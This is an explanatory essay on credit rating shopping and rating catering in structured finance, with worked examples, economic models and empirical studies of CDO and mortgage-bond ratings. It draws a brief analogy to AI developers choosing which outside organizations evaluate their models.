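# Rating shopping and the alternatives to raters chosen by the rated: credit ratings and AI evaluation

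## How bonds are rated and who picks the rater

A credit rating is a private agency's opinion, expressed in a few letters, about how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Three agencies, S&P Global Ratings, Moody's and Fitch, produce most of the ratings in the United States, and investors use the letters to compare debts they have no time to analyse themselves. For about fifty years, the issuer of a bond (the company, government or bank-sponsored vehicle that sells it) has usually picked the agency and paid its fee. An issuer can therefore ask several agencies for a view and publish only the most favourable, a practice economists call rating shopping. AI developers are in a similar position, since they mostly choose the outside organizations that test their models. Credit ratings have a much longer record, which shows how such an arrangement works and what happened when people tried to change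 it.

### What the letters mean

S&P and Fitch use grades that run from AAA at the top through AA, A, BBB, BB, B and CCC down to D, which marks a borrower already in default. Plus and minus signs divide most of the grades further, so that A+ is one step, or notch, above A and two above A−. Moody's uses different symbols for the same scale (Aaa, Aa1, Aa2 and so on). The ten notches from AAA to BBB− are called "investment grade", and everything below them is "speculative grade" or, informally, junk.

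The letters rank debts by credit risk but do not promise a particular probability of default. S&P and Fitch look mainly at the chance that a borrower fails to pay, while Moody's also weighs how much investors would lose in a default. Ratings do not measure whether a bond is fairly priced or easy to resell, so an AAA bond can lose a good deal of its market value when interest rates rise without the rating having been wrong.

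No public authority checks the grades themselves. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) registers rating agencies as "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations", or NRSROs, and examines each one every year, but the law bars it from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. Jessica Kane, then director of the SEC's Office of Credit Ratings, explained in her speech *The SEC's Office of Credit Ratings and NRSRO Regulation* that the SEC may examine whether an agency follows its own procedures but may not prescribe what goes into its criteria. The SEC's annual staff report (2025) adds that registration is not a "seal of approval" and leaves users to judge the quality of ratings. Because highly rated bonds rarely default in any given year, it may take users a long time to see from losses that an agency has become too generous.

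### How a pool of loans becomes an AAA bond

To rate an ordinary corporate bond, the agency studies a company and assigns a grade. In structured finance, a bank pools many loans in a vehicle created for the purpose and sells bonds paid from the pool. These bonds come in layers, or tranches, which absorb losses in a fixed order.

Take an invented pool of 100 loans of $1 million each, $100 million in all. The bank cuts it into three tranches. The lowest, worth $8 million, has no rating and takes the first losses; bankers call it the equity tranche. Above it sits a $12 million tranche rated BBB, and above that an $80 million tranche rated AAA. If *L* is the total loss on the pool, and a tranche begins to lose money once losses pass *A* and has nothing left once they reach *D*, then

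loss to the tranche = min(max(*L* − *A*, 0), *D* − *A*).

For the BBB tranche *A* is $8 million and *D* is $20 million. Three possible outcomes show how the order works.

| Loss on the pool | Equity ($8m) loses | BBB ($12m) loses | AAA ($80m) loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5m | $5m | nothing | nothing |
| $15m | $8m | $7m | nothing |
| $25m | $8m | $12m | $5m |

Subordination is the share of the pool that absorbs losses before a given tranche does. The AAA tranche here has subordination of 20% and the BBB tranche 8%. The structure moves risk into the lower tranches without making any of the loans safer.

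The rating agency's judgment determines the size of those layers. Suppose an agency thinks an AAA tranche should survive a slump in which 40% of the loans default and the lender loses half of each defaulted loan. The pool would then lose 40% × 50% = 20%, so the agency asks for 20% subordination. A competing agency might assume the same defaults but expect to recover 60% of each defaulted loan. It would ask for only 40% × 40% = 16%, and the bank could sell $84 million of AAA bonds from the same pool instead of $80 million. If AAA investors accept 5% interest and BBB investors want 7%, moving that $4 million from BBB to AAA saves the bank $80,000 a year. Real models also count the interest that the pool earns and many other details, but the bank has the same incentive to choose the agency that asks for less subordination.

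This makes leniency hard to see. Both versions of the deal are rated AAA, and the difference between the agencies shows up only in how much protection there is beneath the AAA bonds. Both agencies may be acting in good faith. Competent analysts disagree about recovery rates in a future slump, and an issuer that can choose among honest opinions still gains by choosing the most favourable.

### From the first enquiry to the published rating

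The bank that arranges a structured deal usually approaches several agencies before committing to any, and sends each one data on the loans and a proposed structure. The agencies run their models and reply with preliminary ratings, which indicate the grade each tranche would get or, equivalently, the subordination each grade would need. The arranger can compare these replies, drop some weak loans, enlarge a tranche, and ask again.

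The issuer then hires one or more of the agencies. Each hired agency does the full analysis, has a committee vote on the rating, and typically publishes a report for investors before the sale. Most of the fee is traditionally due when the deal closes and the agency issues its final rating. A smaller annual fee pays for monitoring afterwards. An agency that gave a stricter preliminary view and lost the business earns little or nothing from the deal, and investors normally never see its view.

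Figures that SEC staff took from a trade database give an idea of how arrangers use this freedom when they sell commercial mortgage-backed securities (CMBS), which are bonds backed by loans on offices, shops and other business property. In 2023 arrangers sold 26 "conduit" deals, which pool the mortgages of many borrowers. Fitch and KBRA (the Kroll Bond Rating Agency) each rated all 26, and Moody's and S&P each rated 13, an average of three agencies per deal. The dollar amounts that Moody's and S&P rated add up almost exactly to the segment's total, which suggests that arrangers picked one or the other as the third agency. DBRS, which the research firm Morningstar owns, rated 9 of the 25 conduit deals in 2022 and none in 2023.

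These numbers don't show why DBRS dropped out. It may have applied a stricter standard, but price, staffing or investors' preferences could also explain it. Its exit does show that an agency can lose its place in a whole segment within a year. The number of agencies per deal also varies by type of deal, and the 35 single-borrower CMBS deals of 2023 had on average 1.7 of these agencies each. The database counts an agency as having rated a whole deal even if it rated only the safest tranche, so it understates how finely an arranger can divide the work.

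### Why bonds need ratings even when investors doubt them

Investors want ratings partly because regulations rely on them. If they wanted ratings only for information, an agency that became careless would gradually lose its customers. In 1936 US bank regulators barred banks from buying bonds that the rating manuals treated as speculative. In 1975 the SEC began to use ratings from recognized agencies to decide how much capital brokers must hold, and it introduced the NRSRO label for that purpose. Later rules on money-market funds, bank capital and pension investments also used ratings. Under these rules, a bond's grade determined whether a buyer could hold it and at what cost, so a high grade was valuable to buyers whatever they thought of the analysis behind it.

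After many AAA mortgage securities failed in the 2008 financial crisis, Congress set out to end federal regulations' reliance on credit ratings. According to UNSW's *SEC Report on Review of Reliance on Credit Ratings*, Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, required each federal agency to review its regulations, remove any requirement to rely on credit ratings, and substitute a standard of creditworthiness that it found appropriate. The SEC revised its rules, and US bank regulators replaced ratings with other measures, including a formula for the capital that banks hold against securitized loans.

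Section 939A bound only federal agencies. In the United States the states regulate insurance, and their regulators, who coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), still accept NRSRO ratings. An insurer must hold capital against each bond it owns, and the lower the bond's grade, the more capital it must hold. SEC staff report that insurers commonly use ratings to determine this capital charge, including private ratings, which only the client and chosen investors see. An insurer therefore has a reason to want a high rating, whether or not it pays for the rating, unlike an investor who only wants an accurate one.

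The reform also did not cover private contracts. Pension plans, endowments and mutual funds often give their managers mandates that limit purchases to bonds above a certain grade, and SEC staff find that these mandates commonly require ratings from named agencies. Bonds rated by those agencies are easier to sell, so issuers have a reason to hire them regardless of the quality of their work. These requirements also limit shopping, since an arranger can choose only among the agencies its buyers accept. They are a serious barrier for new agencies, because investors must accept an agency's ratings before issuers will pay for them.

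### How the issuer came to pay

Investors originally paid for bond ratings. John Moody published his first ratings of American railroad bonds in 1909, in a manual he sold to investors, and the firms that became S&P and Fitch entered the business in the following years. The agencies earned their income from subscribers, chose which bonds to cover and worked largely from public information. Issuers paid nothing and had no say in whether a rating appeared.

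Moody's began charging corporate issuers for ratings in 1970, Fitch did the same at about that time, and S&P followed for corporate bonds in 1974. Economists later used S&P's delay to test whether who pays affects the rating. Historians of the industry usually give several reasons for the switch. Cheap photocopying let subscribers share manuals with many people who hadn't paid. The Penn Central railroad went bankrupt in 1970 and left holders of its short-term debt unpaid, which frightened lenders and made sound companies more willing to pay for proof that they were sound. Bonds were also becoming more complicated, and analysing them cost more than subscriptions brought in. Finally, regulation had made a rating worth paying for, because issuers could not sell to certain buyers without one.

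There is little evidence for any single cause of the switch to charging issuers. Regulation alone fits the dates poorly, because the rules for banks were more than thirty years old by then and the SEC's rule for brokers came after the switch. Photocopiers had been in offices for about a decade. Free copying and the Penn Central shock together explain the timing more plausibly, though the agencies may simply have found that issuers would pay far more than readers. A few agencies still sell ratings to investors.

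### Who rates the market now

Ten agencies held NRSRO registration at the end of 2024. Their shares of all outstanding ratings, which the SEC staff report compiled for the end of 2023, were as follows. (The SEC's *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies* page lists a later edition, dated April 2026.)

| Agency | All ratings | Government bonds | Corporate issuers | Asset-backed securities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
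| S&P | 50.0% | 55.1% | 43.5% | 20.2% |
| Moody's | 31.7% | 33.5% | 26.1% | 27.5% |
| Fitch | 12.5% | 10.2% | 16.8% | 19.5% |
| DBRS | 3.0% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 22.9% |
| KBRA | 1.4% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 9.8% |
| Egan-Jones | 0.7% | not registered | 6.7% | not registered |
| Four others | 0.7% | 0.1% | 4.1% | under 0.1% |

S&P, Moody's and Fitch held 94.15% of all ratings, down from 98.8% in 2007, and took 91.9% of the industry's revenue in 2023. Government bonds, mostly the many small issues of American states and towns, account for more than three quarters of all ratings and inflate the largest firms' totals. A bond can also have several ratings, so a firm's share of ratings doesn't show what share of bonds it rates. According to S&P Global's *Ratings*, S&P rated about 77% of the $2.9 trillion of addressable debt issued in the US market in 2024.

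Asset-backed securities are the exception to this concentration. In 2011 the SEC estimated that the three largest agencies had issued about 94% of outstanding structured finance ratings (Federal Register, 2011). By the end of 2023 their share of the asset-backed category was 67%. Part of that fall occurred because DBRS moved many of its ratings into the category from government securities in 2023. But the figures for new deals also suggest real competition in some parts of the market. In 2023 DBRS rated 88% of student-loan deals by value, and KBRA rated every securitization of a whole business's revenues. DBRS rated no collateralized loan obligations, which pool loans to companies. An issuer of structured bonds therefore often has four or five agencies to approach, whereas investors expect a large company selling ordinary bonds to use S&P and Moody's. For this reason, most research on rating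 shopping concerns structured finance.

### Three questions about any assessor

The old arrangement differs from the new one in who chooses the assessor, who pays, and who sees an unfavourable result. The same three questions apply to any scheme in which one party assesses another.

When agencies sold their ratings in manuals, they chose which bonds to rate, subscribers paid them, and every subscriber saw the poor grades. Now the issuer chooses the agency, within limits set by investors' mandates, and pays it, with much of the fee due only if the deal goes through. Usually only the agency and the issuer or its bank know about an unfavourable preliminary rating, and the issuer can drop that rating and hire another agency.

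Who chooses the rating agency, who pays it, and who sees its ratings can vary independently, which is easy to miss when people debate only fees. A public board could choose the agency while the issuer still paid. An investor could pay and still keep a bad rating to itself, or prefer a generous one because its capital charge depends on the rating. An issuer could continue to choose and pay the agency but have to disclose every preliminary rating it received. Currently, an investor who sees AAA ratings from two agencies usually cannot tell whether the arranger asked two agencies or five.

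## How shopping for a rating raises the published grade

Issuers can choose which agency's rating to publish, so published grades can be too high on average even when every agency is careful and unbiased.

### A worked example with unbiased raters

Suppose the AAA tranche of a certain kind of loan pool needs 20% subordination. No agency knows this figure, so each one estimates it. The errors are independent across agencies and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Every agency is therefore right on average, and about two thirds of the estimates fall between 17% and 23%.

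An issuer that asks one agency will hear 20% on average. An issuer that asks three and hires the one with the lowest figure can expect

20 − 0.846 × 3 ≈ 17.5%,

because the lowest of three independent normal draws lies on average 0.846 standard deviations below the mean. On a $1 billion pool, the issuer then sells about $825 million of AAA bonds instead of $800 million. If AAA investors accept 5% interest and BBB investors want 7%, as in the earlier example, the extra $25 million saves the issuer about $500,000 a year.

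Buyers often want more than one rating. Cohen (2011), in *Rating Shopping in the CMBS Market*, explained that before the 2008 crisis arrangers of commercial mortgage securities hired two or three agencies, because regulations and investment mandates had historically called for two ratings. The arrangers then sized the AAA tranche to suit the strictest agency they had hired. If Moody's required 14% subordination and Fitch 15%, the deal used 15%. So when an issuer needs two ratings, the second-lowest estimate sets the size of the AAA tranche.

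| Agencies asked | Average subordination if one rating is enough | Average subordination if two are needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.3% | 21.7% |
| 3 | 17.5% | 20.0% |
| 4 | 16.9% | 19.1% |
| 5 | 16.5% | 18.5% |
| 6 | 16.2% | 18.1% |

With three agencies, a two-rating requirement happens to remove the bias, because the middle of three estimates is right on average. With six agencies, the bias returns and the issuer sells about $19 million too much as AAA, so the protection weakens as agencies enter the market. The European Union has required two ratings for structured products since 2013. Karimov, Kara and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Impact of Regulatory Changes on Rating Shopping and Rating Catering Behavior* that a bond with two published ratings may still have a third that the issuer suppressed.

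The example exaggerates the effect of shopping because real agencies use similar data and methods, so their errors overlap. If half the variance in the errors were common to all agencies, the lowest of three estimates would average 18.2%. But common errors can leave AAA bonds with too little protection even if no issuer shops, as when every agency underestimates how far property prices can fall.

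The bias is also proportional to the spread of the estimates. With errors of 1 point instead of 3, the lowest of three estimates would average 19.2%, and few issuers would bother to shop for a rating. The same arithmetic applies to an AI developer that runs several evaluations and publishes the best score.

### Complexity and investors who do not correct

Issuers have paid for ratings since the 1970s, but complaints of widespread rating inflation came mostly in the 2000s. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, try to explain the delay. They define a more complex asset as one whose ratings contain more noise, and note that sales of one complex product, CDOs built from structured bonds, grew from under $10 billion in 2000 to nearly $200 billion in 2006.

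In one model, an issuer can buy a private "shadow" rating from one or both of two agencies, and it pays a further fee for each rating it publishes. It then auctions the asset to risk-averse investors. Publishing both ratings raises the price by reducing investors' uncertainty, but hiding the lower one can also raise the price by making the asset look better. For a simple asset, the two ratings are nearly the same, so the issuer gains little by hiding one. As complexity grows, the ratings differ more and hiding the lower one becomes worthwhile. At very high complexity, the ratings are so noisy that investors mostly ignore them, issuers stop buying them, and the upward bias in published ratings disappears.

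An issuer that intends to shop may prefer to make its security more complex, because agencies will then disagree more and the best rating on offer will be higher. If issuers publish only the most favourable rating, adding more agencies either leaves the bias unchanged or increases it, as the table above shows.

All this assumes that investors treat each published rating as an unbiased estimate. Skreta and Veldkamp defend the assumption by arguing that investors had learned about ratings from simple assets and needed years of defaults on complex assets to discover the difference. They also concede, in a footnote, that if investors fully understood what issuers were doing, they would treat every missing rating as bad news, and issuers would have to publish every rating. The model is therefore more convincing for a market whose products have recently changed than for one where shopping has gone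 on for decades.

### Trusting investors and agencies that may lie

In Skreta and Veldkamp's model, agencies always report what they believe. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro's *The Credit Ratings Game* (2010; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2012) allows agencies to lie and examines when they would.

In this model, an investment is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one never defaults, and a bad one defaults with probability *p*. The agency receives a private signal of the investment's quality that is right with probability *e*. It shows the issuer a report and earns its fee *f* only if the issuer buys and publishes the report. Issuers never buy a bad report. Some investors are sophisticated and understand the agency's incentives, while the others trust whatever it publishes. If the agency rates an investment good despite a bad signal and the investment defaults, investors find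 out and ignore the agency from then on, so it loses future profits of *R*.

An agency with a bad signal can report honestly and earn nothing, or call the investment good and earn the fee. It inflates the rating when

*f* > *e* × *p* × *R*,

where *e* × *p* is the chance that the investment really is bad and then defaults. If *e* is 80% and *p* is 25%, to take invented figures, that chance is 20%, and a fee of $1 million makes lying worthwhile unless the agency's reputation is worth more than $5 million. The fee an agency can charge for an inflated rating rises with the number of trusting investors. Bolton and colleagues therefore expect most inflation in booms, when more investors are trusting and fewer investments fail.

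In the model by Bolton and colleagues, competition does harm even if the agencies are honest. Suppose each agency's signal is right 80% of the time. With one agency, a bad investment gets a good report 20% of the time. With two, it gets at least one good report 36% of the time (1 − 0.8²), and the issuer can publish that one alone. Trusting investors then buy too much. For a broad range of assumptions, the paper finds that a market with two agencies is less efficient than a market with one, despite the extra information a second opinion could provide. It doesn't find that competition always makes agencies lie more, since two competing agencies earn less from an inflated rating than a monopolist would, though they probably also have less future business to lose.

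The model takes the share of trusting investors as given and assumes that investors can tell after a default whether the agency lied or made an honest mistake. Bolton and colleagues call the second assumption "somewhat extreme", and it probably makes the agencies look more honest than they are. An agency that can pass off a lie as a modelling error risks less of its reputation, so it would inflate ratings more often than the formula implies.

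### Rational investors who cannot count the ratings

In Sangiorgi and Spatt's model (*Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias*, 2015), issuers may shop for ratings even though agencies are honest and investors are rational rather than trusting.

The effect of rating shopping depends on whether investors can see which agencies the issuer has paid for a rating. If they can, hiding a rating is pointless, because investors know the issuer would publish a high rating and conclude that any rating it bought but did not publish was low. If they cannot, a single high rating is ambiguous, because the issuer may have bought only that one or may have bought two and hidden a low one.

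In their numerical example, a project costs 1 and pays 2 if it succeeds. Four in ten projects are good and certain to succeed, the rest are certain to fail, and each rating is right 90% of the time. A project that has received only one rating, a high one, is worth 1.71 on average, and one with two high ratings is worth 1.96. A project with one high and one low rating is worth only 0.80, less than it costs. If an issuer with a high first rating buys a second 68% of the time and hides it when it is low, investors who know this will pay 1.43 for a project with a single published high rating.

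Investors break even at that price, because they overpay for projects with a hidden low rating and underpay for the rest. The waste comes from funding projects that nobody should fund, which go ahead because an issuer with one high and one low rating can sell something worth 0.80 for 1.43.

Issuers as a group would be better off if they could promise not to shop for ratings, but Sangiorgi and Spatt find that agencies have a reason to keep their dealings with issuers secret. Agencies can charge more for a rating that the issuer can withhold, because it is worth more to the issuer. This may explain why agencies have not prevented shopping by announcing their clients.

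The model relies on the demanding assumption that investors know how often issuers buy a second rating and hide it. Hiding low ratings is also only one of the model's several possible equilibria. The case against secrecy does not depend on that equilibrium, because Sangiorgi and Spatt show that when a second rating is cheap enough to produce, every equilibrium of a market where issuers can buy ratings secretly wastes resources.

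### Why a discount does not end shopping

Investors can correct a grade accurately only if they know roughly how many opinions the issuer collected and how widely such opinions vary. In the worked example, a buyer who knew that the issuer had chosen the lowest of three estimates would add 2.5 points back to 17.5%. A buyer who doesn't know has to apply an average discount to every bond with a single rating. An issuer that asked only one agency gets the same discount, so it has a reason to shop too. Some investors seem to apply such a discount. Kronlund (2019), in *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?*, found that buyers of corporate bonds demand higher yields when shopping has biased the rating upwards.

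Rules tied to letter grades keep shopping profitable even if buyers fully discount inflated ratings, because an insurer can adjust the price it pays for a bond but not the capital charge set by the bond's grade. Suppose that, on the $25 million the issuer moved from BBB to AAA, 1.2 points of the 2-point difference in interest pay for risk and 0.8 points pay an insurer for the extra capital it must hold against a BBB bond. A well-informed insurer would still want the 1.2 points, because the risk has not changed, but it would no longer need the 0.8 points. The issuer can therefore save up to $200,000 a year, and the insurer holds less capital against the bond than its regulator intended.

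Skreta and Veldkamp reach a similar conclusion about investors who may buy only investment-grade assets. These investors gain from an inflated rating because it lets them buy an asset the rule would otherwise forbid, and they can still use everything they know to decide what to pay. Repealing these rules would make a high grade less valuable, but it would not end shopping, because shopping arises in their model even without such rules.

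### Shopping and catering predict different defaults

Shopping doesn't change the agencies' opinions, whereas in rating catering an agency loosens its standard to win or keep the issuer's business. Cohen makes the same distinction between a "selection effect" and "competitive laxity". An inflated AAA rating looks the same in either case, but the two practices should lead to different patterns of default.

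If agencies are honest and issuers only shop, AAA tranches with one published rating should do worse than those with two, because some of their issuers hid a less favourable opinion. In Sangiorgi and Spatt's example, a project with a single published high rating fails 29% of the time and a project with two fails 2% of the time. A gap would exist even without shopping, since two good opinions are better evidence than one. If no issuer hid anything, projects with a single high rating would fail 14% of the time. A higher default rate among bonds with one rating is therefore consistent with shopping, but researchers still need to rule out this simpler explanation.

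When agencies cater to issuers, a tranche with two ratings need not be safer than a tranche with one. Suppose that one agency will accept 16% subordination, and a second agency, whose own method calls for 20%, accepts 16% to keep the business. The second rating then adds no information. Tranches with two ratings may even be riskier if arrangers seek second ratings mainly for large or doubtful deals that are harder to sell. In *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013) found that AAA tranches of CDOs defaulted more often when both S&P and Moody's had rated them, which pure shopping cannot easily explain.

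Under catering, an agency's standard also moves with its competitors' standards, whereas under pure shopping it would be the same without competitors. The most direct way to tell the two apart would be to look at preliminary ratings. If issuers only shop, all the estimates agencies give for pools like the one in the worked example should average 20%, and only the published ones should be lower. If agencies cater, the preliminary estimates should already average less than 20%. Outsiders rarely see these estimates, so economists have to rely on published grades and later defaults.

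### Which remedy reaches which problem

If issuers had to disclose the ratings they did not use, investors could correct for shopping themselves. They would see 17.5% next to the two higher estimates and could average the three. In Sangiorgi and Spatt's model, disclosing only that the issuer bought a rating is enough, because rational investors can infer the rest, though trusting investors would need to see the rating itself. Skreta and Veldkamp doubt that a disclosure rule would work in practice. The line between informal advice and a rating is hard to draw, and an arranger can change a deal slightly so that the unwelcome rating no longer applies to it.

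Disclosure does little about catering. If all three agencies have already come down to 16%, investors will see three estimates that agree.

An agency that inflates ratings to please issuers does so for the revenue, so a remedy has to change how it is paid. In Bolton and colleagues' model, the agency has no reason to inflate a rating if the issuer pays up front, whatever the result. The issuer can still publish only the better of two ratings, so Bolton and colleagues recommend combining upfront payment with mandatory disclosure of every rating. Upfront payment is also less effective when an agency hopes for repeat business, because an issuer that dislikes a rating can take its next deal elsewhere.

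Shopping and catering both end if leniency brings an agency no revenue, on this deal or later ones. For that, someone other than the issuer must choose the agency, and the rating must be published whatever it is. The issuer then gets one estimate, which averages 20% in the worked example, and the agency gains nothing by lowering it. Individual estimates would still be off by about 3 points, and the agency would have less reason to improve them if its income did not depend on their quality. Skreta and Veldkamp raise this objection to having a single regulated agency rate every bond, which would prevent shopping but give the agency little incentive to provide reliable ratings.

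## What the data show about shopping and lenient raters

Economists have looked for shopping and catering without seeing the opinions that issuers rejected. They have compared published ratings with the agencies' own models, measured the extra interest that investors demand on bonds with fewer ratings, and checked whether an agency's standards change when a competitor gains business. Most of the evidence comes from structured bonds sold before 2008, because later downgrades showed which ratings had been too high.

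### CDO ratings and the agency's own model

A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) pools loans or other bonds, often tranches of earlier securitizations, and divides the pool into new tranches. To rate a CDO, an agency has to estimate how likely each asset is to default and how strongly the defaults are correlated. Correlation matters a great deal to the top tranche. Suppose a pool holds ten bonds, each with a 10% chance of default, and the AAA tranche loses money only if four or more default. That happens about 1.3% of the time if the bonds default independently, and 10% of the time if they all default together.

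*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2012) uses one agency's data on 916 CDOs sold between 1997 and 2007. It compares the share of each CDO that could be rated AAA under the agency's model with the share the agency actually rated AAA. Griffin and Tang later identified the agency as S&P. The model was fairly standard, since its results had a correlation of 0.82 with those of a simple simulation that Griffin and Tang ran. But the actual AAA shares had a correlation of only 0.49 with the model's.

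In 84% of the CDOs, the agency rated more of the deal AAA than its model allowed, and the average addition was 12.1 percentage points. The additions were largest where the model allowed the least AAA. In the fifth of CDOs with the lowest model results, the model allowed 42.6% AAA and the agency granted 69.4%. In the top fifth, the agency added almost nothing and the AAA share was 85.3%. As a result, CDOs with very different model results had AAA tranches of fairly similar size.

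Analysts may have good reasons to depart from a model, for example if a CDO has an unusually skilled manager or insurance against losses. Griffin and Tang tested several such reasons, and none of them explained the additions. CDOs with larger additions also suffered more severe downgrades by July 2009, the opposite of what we would expect if the analysts had known about strengths that the model left out.

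The agency also departed from its published default standard. Only 1.4% of the AAA CDOs that closed before April 2007 met the standard for AAA, and more than nine in ten met only the standard for AA. From about April 1, 2007, most new CDOs complied exactly, but the agency kept using the looser threshold in its follow-up reports on older deals. This looks like a settled practice rather than a series of mistakes. The looser threshold increased the AAA share by only 2.7 percentage points. Griffin and Tang estimate that if the agency had made neither departure, the AAA tranches would on average have been rated BBB, and the 916 CDOs would have been worth about $86 billion less when they were sold.

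The study's main weakness is that it covers one agency and has no information on what competitors were offering. It shows that S&P rated more generously than its own model implied, but the reason could be a wish to please issuers or simple overconfidence. A second paper, Griffin and Tang's *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, looks for the motive inside the agency by comparing the ratings desk, which deals with the banks that bring in business, with the surveillance desk, which monitors bonds after the sale. Both desks used the same model.

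For 355 CDOs, the surveillance desk reported within 180 days of the original rating. In 36.8% of cases it judged the assets to be at least one notch worse than the ratings desk had, and in 9.9% at least one notch better. It also assumed correlations about 15% higher on average. On the surveillance desk's figures, 19.7% of the CDOs had an AAA tranche that failed the agency's own AAA test, but the agency had not downgraded those tranches by the first surveillance report.

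The gap also appears in CDOs whose pools were already almost complete and in those sold before 2007, which suggests that changes in the pools or a worsening housing market between the two reports are not the whole explanation. The surveillance desk's assumptions about correlation also predicted later downgrades better than the ratings desk's did. The surveillance desk may still have had better information about the assets, though Griffin and Tang say the ratings desk was generally thought to have more staff and higher pay.

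### How two agencies reached the same AAA

Griffin and colleagues found that AAA tranches of CDOs with two ratings defaulted more often than those with one, although investors accepted lower yields on the tranches with two. Pure shopping cannot easily explain the higher default rate. In their larger sample of 2,790 CDOs, S&P and Moody's both rated 84.7% of the AAA capital that at least one of them rated. Where both rated a tranche and at least one called it AAA, the other agreed for 96.3% of the capital.

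Griffin and colleagues could see both agencies' assumptions for 716 of the CDOs. On average, the two agencies' default probabilities for the same deal differed by 30.3% and their default correlations by 57.2%. When the researchers ran both sets of assumptions through one model, the resulting AAA tranches differed in size by 10.5%. Yet the agencies usually approved AAA tranches of the same size.

Moody's and S&P closed the gap by departing from their models. When Moody's assumptions allowed 10% more AAA than S&P's, S&P added about 7% to its model's result. When S&P's assumptions were more generous, Moody's added about 3.5%. The agencies did not discuss deals with each other, but a banker could tell one of them what the other had indicated. Eric Kolchinsky, who ran Moody's ratings of CDOs backed by asset-backed securities, told the official US inquiry into the crisis that he had managed to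 refuse only one doubtful deal. The banker on that deal hired another agency and got the two AAA ratings he wanted.

These additions also predicted later downgrades, and an agency that was initially more pessimistic about a pool later downgraded it further than its competitor did. This suggests that the agencies had set aside opinions they still held. Vink, Nawas and van Breemen (2019) found a similar pattern in pre-2007 collateralized loan obligations (CDOs made of company loans). Complex deals had two ratings more often than simple ones, and the agencies were more likely to have adjusted those ratings to match.

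This is the best evidence for catering, but it has gaps. Griffin and colleagues point out that their regressions only approximate the dealings between the agencies. They add that S&P may have been responding to information about the assets that its model left out and that Moody's had also noticed. The CDOs with one rating were a minority and may have differed from the rest in other ways. An earlier study by Benmelech and Dlugosz found that asset-backed securities with a single rating were downgraded more often, which is consistent with rating shopping. But their data ended in January 2008, before most of the downgrades, and most of the tranches had two or three ratings.

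### Mortgage bonds and the yields investors asked for

A few large banks sold many of the bonds backed by US home loans, so an agency that displeased one of them risked losing many deals. *Are All Ratings Created Equal?* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2011) tested whether those banks got easier ratings on mortgage bonds that private issuers sold between 2000 and 2006 without the backing of the government-sponsored mortgage companies. It measured an issuer's size by its market share in the previous year.

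In 2000, large and small issuers had nearly the same share of their deals rated AAA. The large issuers' share then became higher, and the gap was widest in 2006. This comparison is weak evidence because researchers cannot see everything that affects loan quality, so He and colleagues also compared yields on bonds with the same grade. During the boom of 2004 to 2006, investors demanded a spread (the extra interest over a safe benchmark) about 10% higher on large issuers' tranches, or roughly 0.15 percentage points on an average spread of 1.47 points. They found no such difference in earlier years. By April 2009, the prices of large issuers' boom-time tranches had also fallen about 10% further than those of small issuers' tranches.

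Investors also demanded higher spreads on bonds below AAA when fewer agencies had rated them. Tranches with one rating had spreads about 9% higher than those with three, and tranches with two ratings about 4% higher. At the average spread, 9% is about 0.13 percentage points, or $130,000 a year on $100 million of bonds. He and colleagues interpret this as investors charging for the possibility that issuers had shopped for ratings, but it could also reflect the smaller amount of information behind a single rating.

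The price falls are also hard to interpret because many holders were selling in April 2009 because they needed cash, so prices reflected this need as well as expected losses. When He and colleagues compared each issuer's tranches only with that issuer's other tranches, the larger price fall remained only among those rated below AAA.

The mortgage investors seem more alert than the CDO investors, since CDO yields at sale did not reflect the agencies' departures from their models. This may be because a buyer could see who issued a mortgage bond and count its ratings, but could not easily see how far an agency had strayed from its own model.

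### Commercial mortgages and the capital rules

In commercial mortgage bonds (CMBS), the dispute is about why agencies became more generous. Cohen studied about $645 billion of deals from 2001 to 2007, when AAA subordination fell until the end of 2004 and then stayed at around 12%. He estimated how much subordination each deal should have had given the risk of its loans, using data that included the agencies' own assessments of those loans, which he collected from more than 750 reports to investors. He then looked for influences unrelated to risk.

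One such influence was the share of recent deals that had hired Fitch, which usually got less of this business than Moody's or S&P. When that share was about 10 percentage points higher, AAA subordination was about 0.3 points lower in 2004–05 and 0.24 points lower in 2006–07. Deals that used Fitch and only one of its two larger competitors had about half a point less subordination than deals that used Moody's and S&P. Both results make sense if arrangers hired Fitch when it asked for less subordination and the other two agencies loosened their standards to avoid being replaced. Cohen says his method cannot separate these two effects.

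The effects are also small. Fitch's share rose from about 57% to 65% between 2004–05 and 2006–07, which on Cohen's estimate would have reduced subordination by only about 0.2 points. Cohen found a much larger change in how the agencies responded to loan-to-value ratios (the loan as a share of the property's value). In 2001–03, each extra percentage point in the ratio raised AAA subordination by about 0.45 points, but by 2006–07 it raised it by less than 0.1 points. Over the same years, the agencies' own estimates of the average ratio rose above 100%, meaning they thought the average loan exceeded the value of the building, yet they required little extra protection against that risk.

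Stanton and Wallace (2012), in *CMBS Subordination, Ratings Inflation, and Regulatory-Capital Arbitrage*, attribute the decline mainly to bank regulation. From January 2002, a US bank that held $100 of AA or AAA commercial mortgage bonds (CMBS) needed $1.60 of capital against them, down from $8. The requirement for BBB bonds did not change. Yields on AA and AAA CMBS then fell relative to corporate bonds of the same grade, while yields on lower grades did not fall comparably. Agencies also upgraded lower CMBS tranches to AA or AAA faster than similar residential mortgage bonds, for which the rules had not changed.

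Stanton and Wallace found that in 582 CMBS deals, the underlying loans changed little while subordination kept falling. They calculate that with 2000 subordination levels, the senior bonds in most deals sold in 2005 would have had no losses. They also doubt that the buyers were naive, because insurers, mutual funds, banks and government-sponsored companies held over 90% of CMBS in 2007. In their view, buyers accepted inflated grades because the grades reduced the capital they had to hold. Agencies then had less reason to investigate, since a high grade was valuable whether or not it was accurate.

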